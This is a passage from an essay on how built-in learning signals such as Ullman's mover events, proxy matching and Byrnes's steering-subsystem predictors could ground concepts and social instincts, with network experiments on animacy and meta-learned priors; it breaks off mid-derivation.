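The argument fails if the wrong examples resemble one another. If a single rolling ball had caused most of the false alarms, patches with the ball would be common in the class examples and rare elsewhere, and the classifier would learn balls as well as hands. The high precision suggests that this was not much of a problem, at least among the highest-scoring patches. Counting hands can also fail to reveal that the classifier has learned what surrounds them. A hand 40 pixels wide fills only about a fifth of a 90-pixel patch,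 and much of the rest may be wrist and sleeve. Those appear with nearly every hand, so training doesn't teach the classifier to ignore them.

### Why an infant's own hands teach less

Infants often wave their hands in front of their faces, which seems like an even better source of examples. Ullman and colleagues tested this with cameras placed close to the heads of two adults. The program extracted large moving parts of the image, most of which were hands, and trained the same type of detector on about as many examples as before.

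The result was much worse. On videos of other people moving their hands freely, the detector's precision was about 15 per cent at 2 per cent recall, compared with 97 per cent for the detector trained on mover events. On videos of people handling objects, its precision never reached 5 per cent. Longer recordings of the same kind made little difference.

Ullman attributes the gap to how different one's own waving hand looks from someone else's hand grasping a cup. He adds that infants first become good at recognising other people's hands as they grasp things, as one would expect if they learned from mover events. I would put some weight on this, but the experiment changed more than the point of view. The own-hands videos had a much lower resolution, and the background examples came from pictures without people instead of from the area around the hands. Still, the gap is so large that the proportion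 of correct labels is unlikely to be all that matters. Even when nearly all the examples are hands, they can be poor training data if they show the wrong views.

### Appearance and body context teach each other

The first classifier recognises mostly grasping hands, because those are the hands that set off mover events. Tracking adds some variety, since a hand that has just put down a cup may open or turn during the next 2 seconds. To find more varied hands, Ullman and colleagues added an existing algorithm that starts from the face and learns chains of image features leading through the shoulder and arm to the hand. It can locate a hand that is too blurred or unusual to recognise by itself.

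Ullman explains how the two methods help each other. Suppose the program has learned a grasping hand at the end of a bent arm. If it later sees the same bent arm with an open hand, the context method uses the arm to locate the hand, and the program learns the open hand as a new appearance. If it then sees that open hand at the end of a raised arm, the appearance method recognizes the hand, and the program learns the raised arm as a new pose.

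The program does this in rounds. In each round, it takes the current detector's highest-scoring detections, tracks them for up to 2 seconds and cuts out patches around them. It retrains both classifiers on these patches and combines their scores to make the next detector. The first round uses the top 2 per cent of detections, the second the top 10 per cent and the third the top 20 per cent. Starting with a small share matters because mistakes can spread. If many elbows got into the first round's examples, the next detector would find more elbows, which would then be added to the next round's examples. Using two classifiers gives some protection, since a bread roll that looks like a fist is unlikely to be at the end of an arm.

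After three rounds, the detector came close to one that used the same two algorithms but learned from hands that people had labelled. So for these algorithms and videos, the internal teaching signal was nearly as good as human labels, though the comparison doesn't show how close the detector came to the best possible one. The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because the researchers trained on seven videos and tested on an eighth, but only four actors appear in the eight videos, so in most of the tests the program had already seen the same person.

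### Learning where people look

A mover event marks a time and a place, and the gaze learner uses both. People tend to look at an object as they reach for it, but they can look anywhere once they are holding it. Ullman says his group checked this by asking people to pick up objects without telling them why, and that the participants always looked at the object at the moment of contact. The direction from the face to the object at that moment is therefore a good estimate of the direction of gaze.

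At the start of each mover event, the program looks for a face with an off-the-shelf face detector and skips the event if it finds none. It stores a description of the face, which records the directions of the edges in each small area, and the direction from the centre of the face to the cell where the event occurred. It can then judge a new face without a hand or object in view. It finds the 10 stored faces with the most similar descriptions and averages their directions, giving more weight to the closest matches.

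Averaging also makes the method tolerant of mistakes. If nine of the ten neighbours point at 40 degrees and a false alarm leaves the tenth pointing at 100, the equally weighted average is 46 degrees.

For the test, eight people each moved objects between marked spots on a table about 50 times, with no instructions about where to look. The program was always tested on a person it had not seen, after training on the other seven. The researchers marked the first moment of contact in 887 images and used the direction from the face to the object as the correct gaze direction. Two human observers judged the same cropped faces. The researchers then removed images in which the face detector failed or both observers were wrong by more than 30 degrees, leaving 807. On these, the program's accuracy approached that of the observers.

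Removing 80 images, or 9 per cent, was a reasonable way to exclude people who were looking elsewhere, but it may also have excluded some difficult faces. Nobody measured where the eyes were pointing. The right answer was the object's location, so the test depends on the same assumption as the training, that people look at what they reach for. Someone who regularly reached for things without looking at them would make both unreliable.

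The program also probably did not learn gaze in the full sense. It estimates direction only within the flat image, so it can't tell whether a person is looking at something near or far. Ullman's slides for a later talk, in *Digital baby*, describe the model as capturing mainly the direction of the head. It would probably misjudge the gaze of a person who faces a cup while glancing at the door. Infants also start with head direction, so this is a plausible first stage, but head direction can be mistaken for gaze, and the training events do little to teach the program the difference.

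Research on infants gives some support to the idea that gaze following can begin this simply. *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages* tested a prediction from work with a robot and concluded that a low-level learning mechanism with structured input may be enough. Theories in which infants first understand shared attention or the intention to communicate don't predict a difference in accuracy between horizontal and vertical directions, and the paper presents its results as a challenge to those theories. The results make a simple mechanism more credible, though they aren't evidence for mover events in particular.

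### From one signal to the next

Once the program can judge gaze, gaze can become a teaching signal. In Ullman's example, an adult says "look at my blicket" with two unfamiliar objects in view, and infants attach the new word to the object the adult is looking at. Mover events lead to learning about hands and gaze, and gaze leads to learning what words mean. Ullman calls such sequences learning trajectories.

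The same approach can work with other events. In *Digital baby*, Ullman describes a model that learns to separate objects in still images by using examples in which motion has already separated them. Another model learns about containers. When someone lowers a toy into a box, the front of the box hides part of the toy while the toy hides the back of the box, so the box is both in front of the toy and behind it. The model learns from events like this that break the usual rule that one object is in front of the other.

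In each case, the built-in signal is much easier to detect than the concept it teaches. This works because the learner can keep using the concept when the signal is absent. For example, the hand detector can find a hand resting in someone's lap, even though a resting hand can't set off a mover event.

### What else did the model need?

Ullman and colleagues describe the learning as unsupervised, and nobody labelled hands for the program, but they gave it more than the mover detector. It also starts with a face detector, a method for linking faces to hands through the body, and the assumption that a moving thing remains the same thing while the program tracks it. People also chose the percentages for each round of training.

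The face detector is the most important of these, because both the context method and the gaze learner depend on it. When an audience member asked how the program finds faces, Ullman answered that face detection is built in. He defended this by noting that babies look at faces on the day they are born, probably using a crude template such as two dark blobs in a round shape. This is a good defence of the model as an account of infants, but an engineer using the method would still need at least two built-in detectors, and face detectors are usually trained on labelled faces. Only the first hand classifier works without a face detector, and it found just 2 per cent of hands.

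The model's reliance on a stationary camera is a more serious limitation. A mover event requires a cell to be stable for 2 seconds before and after the motion. If the camera turns, nearly every cell changes, and the detector may miss the event. Infants turn their heads and eyes all the time. Ullman's slides cite a head-camera study in which hands were in view and acting on an object in over 80 per cent of frames, so infants probably see plenty of suitable events, but the model as built would have trouble detecting them in that footage. A brain might compensate for its own movements, and a program could try to do the same, but this ability would also have to be built in.

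The scenes were also unusually easy to learn from. Most actors faced the camera from behind a table, and in many videos they used one hand at a time. In an ordinary home, a dog may carry off a toy or a foot may kick a shoe aside, and both events could pass all four tests. The detector would still work if such events were rare or varied. But if the dog moved things as often as the parents did, the program would learn a concept of a hand that also included dogs.

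The experiments therefore show that the mover cue, with these aids, is enough to learn hands in videos like these, but they are much weaker evidence that such a cue is necessary. Ullman also points to a large network that Google and Stanford researchers trained on images from 10 million YouTube videos. It developed units for faces and, less selectively, for cats and upper bodies, but not for hands. This fits his view that networks without such guidance learn whatever is frequent and conspicuous, but the network dates from the same period as the model.

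### Would an artificial mover count as a hand?

If a mechanical gripper had made half the moves in the training videos, about half of the correct mover patches would have shown the gripper, and the classifier would have learned its appearance along with that of hands. Ullman and colleagues predict a similar effect in living learners. If young monkeys repeatedly watch an artificial device move objects, brain regions specific to hands may come to represent the device as well. They also predict that infants will form hand-like expectations about such a device.

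Infants might respond to fewer kinds of movers than the mover detector does. *Infants' Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions* (Kominsky, 2022) reviews evidence that infants readily make sense of an object's motion when it stays in contact with an obviously animate agent, such as a human hand. Adults see this kind of event as causal even when the mover isn't clearly animate, so the psychologist Albert Michotte explained the origin of causal perception without reference to agents. The detector is close to Michotte's view because it has no information about what is alive. If infants' early bias is toward animate agents, a lifeless gripper should be a poor substitute for a hand, and the prediction could fail. Later work on animacy has pursued this alternative.

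The prediction also makes it hard to say which concept the model learned. The closest description may be "thing that looks like what has usually moved objects". "Thing that moves objects" doesn't quite fit, because the finished detector works on still images, responds to idle hands and would probably miss an unfamiliar machine lifting a box. "Hand" doesn't quite fit either, because a different set of videos could have led the model to include grippers. Where hands do nearly all the moving, the learned concept and the human concept of a hand have almost the same members. The context method brings them closer still, since a gripper on a stand has no arm leading back to a face.

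Ullman suggests that the model starts to form the right associations, linking hands with moving objects and gaze with attention. These links exist during training, but the finished classifier only scores image patches. To predict that a hand will move a cup, the program would have to keep the connection between that score and the events the classifier learned from.

Ullman and colleagues make other predictions that could show whether infants use the cue at all. Infants should recognise hands that are handling objects before they recognise other hands, their response to mover events should weaken after repeated exposure, and they may prefer to look at faces just after seeing a mover event. The artificial mover would better test what the cue teaches. If infants raised around a robot arm expected it to pursue goals as a hand does, they would have learned a concept of things that move objects,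 of which hands are the most common example.

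## Can a prior fixed in advance point at a concept that has not been learned yet?

The detector in the hand model works on image motion, which is available from the first frame. A harder case is an innate reaction to something the learner understands only later, such as a fear of death. The reaction needs an input that is on when the learner thinks about death and off otherwise. But the pattern of activity that will represent death doesn't exist when the prior is fixed, so it is unclear what to connect the reaction to.

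AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have debated since 2022 whether the human genome faces this obstacle. According to the inaccessibility argument, which started the debate, it does, so genes can't directly build in most human values and biases. If that is right, whatever is innate about caring for one's family must work through something simpler than a detector for thoughts about family.

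### Why a learned concept has no known address

If two units in a hidden layer of ten trade places and keep all their connections, the network computes exactly what it did before. So when the starting weights are random, training is equally likely to produce any order of the units. If one unit comes to represent trees, a prior set before training to point at the seventh unit has a one in ten chance of pointing at the right one. The odds are worse if the concept is a pattern across many units.

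The inaccessibility argument applies the same reasoning to the brain:

1. People learn concepts such as death during their lives, in a cortex whose fine connections start out largely random.
2. The place and form in which the brain stores a concept therefore differ from person to person, and DNA can't specify them in advance.
3. A circuit that responds to thoughts of death needs to know that place and form, or needs some other way to find the concept.
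4. For most concepts, no other way is plausible.
5. So the genome can't directly specify such circuits for most concepts.

The conclusion also applies to circuits that would detect being cheated, having wasted money on a failing project, or meeting someone of higher status. It is compatible with genes helping to shape every concept an adult has. Similarly, a programmer who writes a training program and picks the data shapes everything the network learns, but still can't say which unit will stand for trees.

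The argument does not apply to detectors connected to the senses. The cells that carry signals out of the retina are in predictable places, so genes could specify a circuit that takes input from them and responds to cute faces.

People blind from birth give us a good reason to doubt that caring about others depends on finding the concept of a person in a fixed location, even one defined relative to other concepts. Development does put some concepts in predictable relative places. Edge detectors form in the first visual area of the cortex and shape detectors further along, so perhaps the concept of a person always forms at about the same distance from both. But the brains of people blind from birth divide up the work of the cortex very differently, so their concept of a person should end up somewhere else in relation to other concepts. A circuit that checked the usual place would miss it,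 yet blind people care about others as sighted people do. This shift is inferred from the general reorganisation of the brain, not from measurements of where blind people represent other people. The argument also doesn't apply to a circuit that finds the concept in some other way.

The argument comes with a trilemma, according to which at least one of these is true:

- The genome overcomes the obstacle by a method that AI developers could also use.
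- The genome overcomes it by a method that they could not use.
- The genome can't directly address the vast majority of interesting human concepts and mental events.

At least one item on this list must be true however brains work, so the question is how strong the case is for the last one. The argument's originator favoured it, and in 2022 gave a 3 to 8 per cent chance that the genome accesses several interesting mental events. By October 2024 the originator had raised that estimate to 30 per cent, because researchers had found a way to direct what a network learns from particular data into a chosen part of the network.

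The lowest of these estimates was partly influenced by an old dispute about chicks. Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, thought that chicks peck because of an innate tendency. Daniel Lehrman replied that Kuo's research had traced pecking to movements the chick makes inside the egg. The dispute has little bearing on the question of addresses, because pecking doesn't require a concept that a circuit would have to find.

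### Finding a concept by what it responds to

The fourth step of the argument is the weakest, because a circuit doesn't need an address if it has some information about when the concept is active.

One proposal is to store examples. Suppose the genome contained rough descriptions of ten trees. Once the brain had developed, a circuit could activate those descriptions and connect itself to whichever cells responded most strongly. The proposal is meant only to show that a few examples can pick out a concept without defining it, not to claim that DNA contains pictures of trees. To use made-up numbers, suppose there are a million candidate cells, and a cell unrelated to trees responds to any given example one time in ten. It would respond to all ten with a chance of one in 10 billion, so probably no unrelated cell would pass. A cell for a similar concept, such as "green thing taller than a person",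 is much harder to exclude. It might respond to each example 95 per cent of the time, and would then respond to all ten about 60 per cent of the time.

In principle, the same method could find the concept of death. Death follows severe illness, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves a lion unable to attack. A concept that fits all of these is probably close enough, even if one culture's version includes ghosts and another's does not. But illness, sleep and being unable to act are also learned concepts, so the circuit would have to find those first. A built-in aversion should also appear as soon as children grasp what death is, but they often have to learn that death is bad and is not just a long sleep. And people could come to fear death without any such circuit, because dying would prevent them from getting nearly everything else they want.

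A more promising reply is proxy matching, in which a simple innate circuit stands in for the concept while the brain is learning it. This proxy only has to match the target concept better than it matches other candidates at one stage of development. During that stage, the brain strengthens connections from whatever learned activity coincides with the proxy. Later the learned circuit takes over, and the proxy's mistakes stop mattering. For example, a young bird's proxy for its mother might be "large, nearby, moving and persistent", and the circuit it learns from this would recognise her in particular.

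In the hand model, mover events are the proxy, so the model is a working example of a proxy leading to a concept it doesn't contain. Proponents of proxy matching suggest that jealousy relies on a chain of proxies. Innate circuits first attach attraction to a particular person. Other circuits then respond to that person's smiles, glances and laughter toward someone else. Together, these proxies point at the concept "the person I want is attracted to another".

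It is hard to identify a proxy for more abstract concepts. Nobody in the debate has described a sensory signal that coincides with being cheated often enough to explain why people care so reliably about punishing cheats. Physiological anger is one candidate, but people get angry about many other things. Defenders of the inaccessibility argument add that imprinting, the standard example of proxy matching, isn't evidence against their view, because a mother's appearance was always available to the senses.

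Part of this disagreement is about what "access" means. Proxy matching doesn't give a genetically specified circuit access in the sense of reading a learned concept directly, at least at the start, but it does give evolution access in the sense of reliably causing a particular concept to trigger a particular reaction, wherever a good enough proxy exists. The factual part of the disagreement is how many concepts have such a proxy. Hands and mothers do, but cheating and sunk costs may not.

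### Goals set through signals from the body

Another reply is that evolution could build on older circuits. Living things regulated their bodies, looked for food and avoided danger long before any animal had a cortex, and organisms without nerves still do. So when larger brains evolved, the genome already encoded circuits for hunger, fear and other bodily states. It only had to connect these circuits to the new brain, which received their states as inputs through interoception, the sense of the body's internal condition. The genome didn't have to specify which of the new brain's concepts represented food or danger.

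The new brain learns to predict these inputs along with everything else. A person who sees a stranger with a knife soon has a fast heartbeat and tense muscles, so the learned concept of an armed stranger comes to predict that state. After that, just thinking about the stranger can trigger the old fear circuit. The goal can stay as simple as "not afraid" or "not hungry", and the learned model of the world supplies the details about knives and bakeries.

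This explains how an abstract thought can have a bodily effect without anyone specifying the thought's location in the brain, because the brain learns to connect the thought and the bodily state when they occur together. The explanation works less well for values with no obvious bodily state behind them. The body already regulates hunger, but it is unclear which variable would make someone love their brother. Some proponents treat it as established that concepts are bound to bodily signals, and defenders of the inaccessibility argument have reasonably asked for evidence that this extends to abstract concepts.

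### What heritability can show

In *The heritability of human values*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller criticises shard theory, a wider account of human values that relies on the inaccessibility argument. He thinks the argument would also rule out things that genes do. He points out that the genome can't scan a finished spine or retina either, but genes build both. Variants that build a slightly better organ spread through the population, and no information has to pass back from the organ to the DNA.

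Miller's comparison doesn't answer the argument, which is about how one circuit in a living brain finds its input in another part of that brain, not about how evolution reads a finished brain. Development lays down a route for the fibres of a growing retina, but it prepares no route for a concept learned at the age of five. The comparison does show that people shouldn't be too confident that selection can't build something just because they can't think of the design.

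His main evidence is that values are heritable. He cites a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits in 2,748 papers on twins, which found an average heritability of 0.49 and usually a negligible effect from the environment that siblings share. He puts the heritability of political values at about 40 per cent and lists many other examples, from fussiness about food to religious belief.

But heritability is a ratio,

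*h*² = *V*_G / *V*_P,

where *V*_P is how much a trait varies among the people studied and *V*_G is how much of that variation is due to genetic differences. It doesn't indicate how the genes act. Suppose differences in a taste receptor accounted for half the variation in how much people like coffee. The heritability would be 0.5, even though no gene refers to coffee. Conversely, if everyone feared death equally, there would be no variation to divide, and heritability could not reveal whether the fear was innate.

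Miller also notes that heritability tends to rise with age, which he considers awkward for a theory in which genes set up a few simple rewards and people learn the rest from experience. But such a theory can explain the rise, because people with similar innate rewards may drift toward similar lives as they get more choice. A child who would find authoritarian politics appealing can't adopt them until she comes across them. So the twin studies are strong evidence against any view on which genes hardly affect values, but they don't favour a circuit that finds a concept over a reward that makes certain concepts attractive.

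### A fixed output with learned inputs

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, accepts that we can't know in advance where a learned concept will be stored, and he proposes an answer that doesn't require knowing. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes (2022) divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts with random connections and learns during life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that genes specify, and these circuits also provide the brain's innate rewards. A follow-up, *Social drives 1* (2025), describes these rewards as a reward function under which pain is bad, eating when hungry is good, and "dozens of other things" also matter.

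The two parts have to communicate, which leads to what Byrnes calls the symbol grounding problem. The learning subsystem learns an enormous set of unlabelled patterns, linked by rules of the form "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". One of these patterns represents an acquaintance implying that you are stupid, and the steering subsystem has to produce hurt feelings in response to that pattern and not to millions of others. Byrnes rejects two easy answers as insufficient. If genes wire up the right cells, someone still has to explain how the genes could specify which cells those are. If the brain learns the connection instead, its learning algorithm needs an error signal.

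His solution uses a learned predictor with three connections. It receives a wide range of activity from the learning subsystem as context. Its one output line runs to a genetically specified place in the steering subsystem. The third connection carries a training signal back from the steering subsystem. Whenever that subsystem reacts to something, the signal gives the output the predictor should have produced, and the predictor adjusts its input connections accordingly. The signal arrives after the predictor's output and can come from a very crude detector.

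In the simplest version, the predictor adds up its inputs *x* with weights *w*, so that its output is *y* = *w*·*x*. If the label is *s*, each correction changes the weights by

Δ*w* = *η*(*s* − *y*)*x*,

where *η* sets the size of the step. Nothing in this rule mentions where a concept is. Any input that is active when the label arrives gains weight, wherever it happens to be. The genome only has to specify the ends of the output line and the training line, and both are in parts of the brain whose layout genes control.

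All this assumes that the cortex learns its contents from scratch, and Byrnes admits that one could reject that assumption instead of solving the problem. Miller rejects it, citing brain-imaging studies that found genetic influence on structure and function in every area of the brain. Those findings are evidence against a cortex that is random throughout, but Byrnes's account needs only the fine connections to start out random. Genes can still determine which areas connect to which, much as an engineer chooses the layers of a convolutional network before giving it random weights. In the 2024 version of his theory, Byrnes grants that this layout could indicate whether a pattern concerns sounds or sights, but not whether it was Xiu or Fang who complimented someone.

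### Geese that follow boots

Byrnes's clearest example is filial imprinting. Soon after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object and then follows it around. In nature this is almost always its mother, but a gosling separated from her may imprint on another animal, or even on a boot or a box. Byrnes puts the critical period for imprinting at 13 to 16 hours after hatching.

He proposes that the gosling has a predictor reserved for "mother", with inputs from vision. During the critical period, when a simple image processor called the optic tectum detects something roughly mother-like, it sends the predictor a label meaning that whatever is in view should score highly. When the critical period ends, the error signal drops to zero and stays there, so the predictor keeps what it has learned. The steering subsystem can then reward the gosling for looking at the object and staying close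 to it.

The learning rule above shows how this would work. Suppose the label is 1, the starting output is 0, the step size is 0.2 and the input is scaled to length 1. Each correction removes a fifth of the remaining error, so after ten corrections the output for the mother is about 0.89. A later view of the mother that overlaps 80 per cent with the original would score about 0.71, while a strange goose with a 30 per cent overlap would score about 0.27. If the gosling had been looking at a boot instead, the boot would get the high score, and its real mother would get the low score if she appeared later.

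So a gosling can follow a boot even if its predictor works perfectly, because the detector that trained the predictor couldn't tell a boot from a parent, and the labels stopped before anything could correct the mistake. These limitations do little harm in the wild, where the large object next to a newly hatched gosling is almost always a parent. The built-in detector only has to be right for about three hours, in the surroundings where the species evolved.

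The behaviour is much better established than the circuit. Byrnes writes that he feels strongly that his sketch is plausible but hasn't read the literature deeply enough to know whether it is correct. Goslings will follow boots and boxes, which is good evidence that the innate part is crude and that the bird learns the particular object. This doesn't show that one circuit labels examples for another, because a gosling that simply stored an image of whatever large thing was nearby would make the same mistakes. To support Byrnes's version, researchers would need to find a training signal from the optic tectum that is present during the critical period and absent afterwards.

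### From sights to thoughts

Imprinting attaches a reaction to an appearance, which is close to the senses. Fear of spiders goes further, because people also get nervous when someone tells them there is a spider behind them. In Byrnes's account, a brainstem circuit detects skittering movement and triggers a jolt of arousal. A predictor learns which activity in the cortex goes with the jolt, including activity for the appearance of spiders, the idea of a spider, and the word. Later, any of these can make the predictor fire, and its output can be enough to make the steering subsystem react. The innate detector never contained the concept of a spider, and it also responds to centipedes.

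Fear of strangers could develop in a similar way. The brainstem detects an adult by crude cues of sight, sound and smell, and its default response is fear. On a first meeting the child's predictors have no prediction about the stranger, so the child responds with the default fear and the predictors learn to predict it. If the stranger stays and plays and nothing bad happens, the steering subsystem eventually ends the fear response, which gives the predictors a new label. By the next visit they predict safety and the child stays calm. The child could therefore end up afraid of some adults and not others without genes specifying any particular face. Byrnes offers this as practice with the model and doesn't claim that it definitely happens in children.

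Labels of this kind bring back the problem of decoys. If someone is daydreaming about a singer when a spider appears, the predictor might associate fear with the singer. Byrnes's solution is involuntary attention. The brainstem reaction turns the eyes to the spider and pushes the daydream out of the cortex, and the predictor learns only while attention is on what the eyes are seeing. This can't remove every decoy. A critic pointed out that if a spider landed on an old exercise bike, attention would take in the bike as well. Byrnes accepts that the predictor would learn a little fear of exercise bikes, though too little to notice unless spiders kept landing on them. Later encounters with harmless bikes would presumably erase that fear.

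### Reacting to what someone else feels

Social reactions are the hardest case because nothing in an image reliably shows that a friend is disappointed. Byrnes's preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), which grew out of a 2024 post of the same name, addresses this problem by proposing that the brain trains a predictor on a person's own feelings and then applies it to other people's.

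It would happen in four steps:

1. Innate detectors for faces, voices, touch and smell switch on a signal in the steering subsystem that Byrnes calls "thinking of a conspecific", meaning a member of the same species. A predictor learns to switch it on for absent people too.
2. While a person attends to their own body, another predictor learns which activity in the cortex goes with, say, stress. The labels are accurate because the steering subsystem has direct access to the body's state.
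3. When the conspecific signal comes on, attention to the body lapses for a fraction of a second. The cortex's representation of feelings is then free to settle on whatever fits the person in view. If Zoe looks tense, it settles on stress.
4. The predictor reports stress. Its learning is switched off at that moment, so the observer's own calm body doesn't teach it that the report was wrong.

The steering subsystem now has two signals it can interpret, one for the presence of a person and one for stress, and together they indicate that the other person is stressed. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It needn't involve sympathy, and he thinks it also underlies envy and schadenfreude.

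This approach also helps with people blind from birth. A label from voice or touch can train the predictor as well as one from sight, and the predictor can detect the concept of a person wherever the cortex represents it.

To get from the signal to a motive, Byrnes adds a circuit for compassion and spite. In simplified form, its output is

*v* = *a* × *f* × *p*,

where *p* is the other person's apparent pleasure (negative for displeasure), *f* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and *a* is how important the encounter seems. A friend's pain gives a negative *v*, which feels bad and motivates help. An enemy's pain gives a positive one. Byrnes thinks that the same circuit makes people want to be liked. It responds strongly to eye contact, and someone making eye contact is usually thinking about the person they are looking at. So the pleasure it rewards is often pleasure at that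 person.

Under this theory, innate social reactions could respond directly to what others feel but not to what they see or think, because the steering subsystem can use a signal for pain or arousal but not one for saxophones. Being cheated could affect that subsystem only through feelings, or through thoughts that a predictor has already linked to some reaction.

The experimental support is uneven. Byrnes cites rodent studies in which groups of cells in the hypothalamus control innate social behaviour, which is good evidence for genetically specified social circuits there. He is also very confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, though less sure of their exact locations. He has a plausible mechanism and several candidate brain chemicals for the control of attention and learning, but says he doesn't know the details. The case for transient empathetic simulation depends on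 introspection, its fit with the rest of the theory, and his inability to think of another way to build most social instincts. The last reason is weak, because other people have proposed many mechanisms for those instincts.

Byrnes calls the compassion circuit speculative, and the animal evidence for it is thin. Rats will choose the arm of a maze that helps another rat, and will free a trapped rat if they are on friendly terms with it. But he points out that rats might find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding, which would need only a detector connected to the ears. He also expects people with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, to care more about status relative to compassion, but he hasn't checked whether they do.

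The "thinking of a conspecific" signal would be the most useful part to look for, since everything social in the theory depends on it. Byrnes suggests finding one of the innate detectors, such as the one for faces, and testing each group of cells it connects to. The right group should respond to a voice or a touch as well as to a face, and also when the animal senses none of these but has reason to expect company.

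## How can a human-like bias be built into today's networks?

Engineers can do things a genome cannot, such as pay people to label pictures, copy the weights of one network into another, choose what to show a network first, and train a concept into a chosen part of it. These options make it easier to steer a network toward human concepts, but they also make success harder to interpret. If a network does better after such help, it may have acquired a useful bias, or the engineers may have given it more of the answer.

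Treger and Ullman's icon experiments, mentioned earlier, come closest to continuing the hand model. They compare a network that already has the concept "animate" when it learns to predict events with one that has to learn everything at once.

### Learning "animate" before using it

Each frame in their scenes contains two objects and an actor, which may be animate (such as a girl or a hand) or inanimate (such as a suitcase or a book). In the basic task, a network receives three frames and predicts whether the actor will go left or right next. Suppose the actor has gone to a cake on the left, and the cake then changes places with a bag on the right. If the actor is a girl, the correct answer is "right", because she follows the cake, but if it is a suitcase, the correct answer is "left", because it goes the same way again.

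Treger and Ullman compared two networks that both work in two steps. BLIP, a pretrained model that relates pictures to text, turns each frame into a short list such as "cake, bag, girl". BERT, a pretrained language model, then takes the lists for the whole sequence and outputs "left" or "right". In one network, the list includes the extra word "animate", as in "cake, bag, animate girl". They call this network cognitive and the other naive. The cognitive network is given no information about what "animate" implies. Replacing the words with binary codes gave similar results, so what BERT had already learned about girls and suitcases doesn't seem to explain the results.

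There were four experiments, and the second had several parts. Each figure below is an average over 15 runs, and guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Experiment | Extra information for the cognitive network | Cognitive | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Three frames, 320 examples | Whether the actor is animate | 100% | about 80% |
| 1. Three frames, 1,280 examples | Whether the actor is animate | 100% | 87% |
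| 2. Five frames, new actors | Whether the actor is animate | 100% | 65% |
| 2. Five frames, scene flipped | Whether the actor is animate | nearly 100% | 68% |
| 2. Five frames, flipped, new actors | Whether the actor is animate | nearly 100% | about 63% |
| 3. Seven frames | Animacy labels in an earlier stage of training | nearly 100% | 60% to 85% |
| 4. One frame | Which object the actor wants | 100% | about 82% |

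In the first experiment, the test scenes contained new objects but the same actors as the training scenes, so a network could do well by learning each actor's habits separately. In the second experiment, the opening frames showed what the actor did when the objects changed places, and the later frames showed the same actor with two new objects. A network could therefore work out from the opening frames how even an unfamiliar actor would behave.

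The naive network seldom managed this. It reached 58 per cent after training on 640 examples with familiar actors. Training on more such examples raised this to 75 per cent, but when the further training and the test used new actors, it reached only 65 per cent. In the flipped scenes, where objects that had been at the top of the frame appeared at the bottom, the cognitive network began with higher accuracy than it had on the original task, so some of its learning had carried over. The naive network began both tasks at about the same accuracy.

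### How much of the gain comes from the labels?

In three of the four experiments, only the cognitive network received the concept label. With that label, the three-frame task requires only one rule: follow the object if the actor is animate, and otherwise repeat the movement. The naive network had to learn that there were two kinds of actor, which actors belonged to each kind, and the rule for each, all from answers of "left" or "right".

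The goal experiment favoured the cognitive network most. Each actor had a favourite object, which appeared with it in ten training frames alongside different distractors. The cognitive network's list included "girl with goal cake", so it only had to find which side the cake was on. The naive network had to learn the favourites of about 32 actors. When the researchers changed the actors and goals, the cognitive network was right almost immediately, but this shows only that it had learned to match a word to a position, which didn't require attributing a goal to anyone.

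The third experiment, on decomposition, is a better test because both networks received the same frames. Treger and Ullman added two frames to the start of each sequence. If the actor changed position between these frames, it was self-propelled and counted as animate. The cognitive network first learned this classification from 320 examples, in about 20 passes through the data. It then used the classification in the five-frame task, with 640 further examples. The naive network received all seven frames at once and learned only from the final answers. It scored about 60 per cent with 640 examples, 74 per cent with twice as many, and 85 per cent with the largest set.

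The number of examples can't explain this gap, since the cognitive network used 960 in total and the naive network did much worse with 1,280. But the cognitive network still had 320 animacy labels that the naive network lacked, so the gap could come from the labels, from learning animacy first, or from both. To separate these effects, researchers would have to give both networks the labels and have one learn animacy before prediction while the other learned the two together.

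The naive network may also have been a weak baseline. Treger and Ullman did not tune the training settings exhaustively, and their learning rate for BERT was one-twentieth of the rate for BLIP. The naive network also did worse on five frames with 640 examples than on three frames with 320, which is odd because the five frames contain more of the information it needs. Its poor performance may have been partly due to difficulty learning from longer inputs rather than to the missing concept.

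The decomposition result still lends some support to the idea behind the hand model. The animacy label depends only on whether an icon moved between two frames, which a simple built-in detector could check. A network that used such a detector to label its own examples would have an internal teaching signal much like mover events, and nobody would need to supply the concept by hand. Real scenes would be harder. For example, a kicked ball may look self-propelled if the kick happened outside the frame.

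The results still show that a network can learn from a few hundred examples how to use an unexplained label that divides actors correctly, and that it learns much less well if it has to find the division itself. Treger and Ullman measured task accuracy and transfer to new tasks but didn't examine the networks' internal activations. So the naive network may have formed part of a concept of animacy that it used poorly, and the cognitive network's "animate" may be little more than a switch between two rules. They also tested large vision-language models on similar scenes, but that test is about what ordinary training provides rather than how to add a bias.

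### Putting a prior into the starting weights

Adding a label works only if someone knows in advance which concept a task needs. A bias in the starting weights could be more general. Meta-learning, introduced earlier, is one way to produce such weights.

McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, applied this to formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by an exact rule. For example, the rule "any number of copies of AB" produces AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. They wrote a probabilistic program that builds rules from a few basic operations and makes rules with fewer operations more likely. The program defines a Bayesian prior, which is a probability for each possible language before the learner has seen any strings. They wanted to transfer this preference for simple rules to an LSTM, a type of network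 that processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward.

In each round, they sampled a language, trained a copy of the LSTM on some of its strings, and tested the copy on others. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that a copy trained in the same way would have done better. If *θ* stands for the starting weights and the copy takes a single training step, a round consists of two changes:

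*θ*′ = *θ* − *α*∇*ℓ*_train(*θ*)

*θ*_new = *θ* − *β*∇*ℓ*_test(*θ*′)

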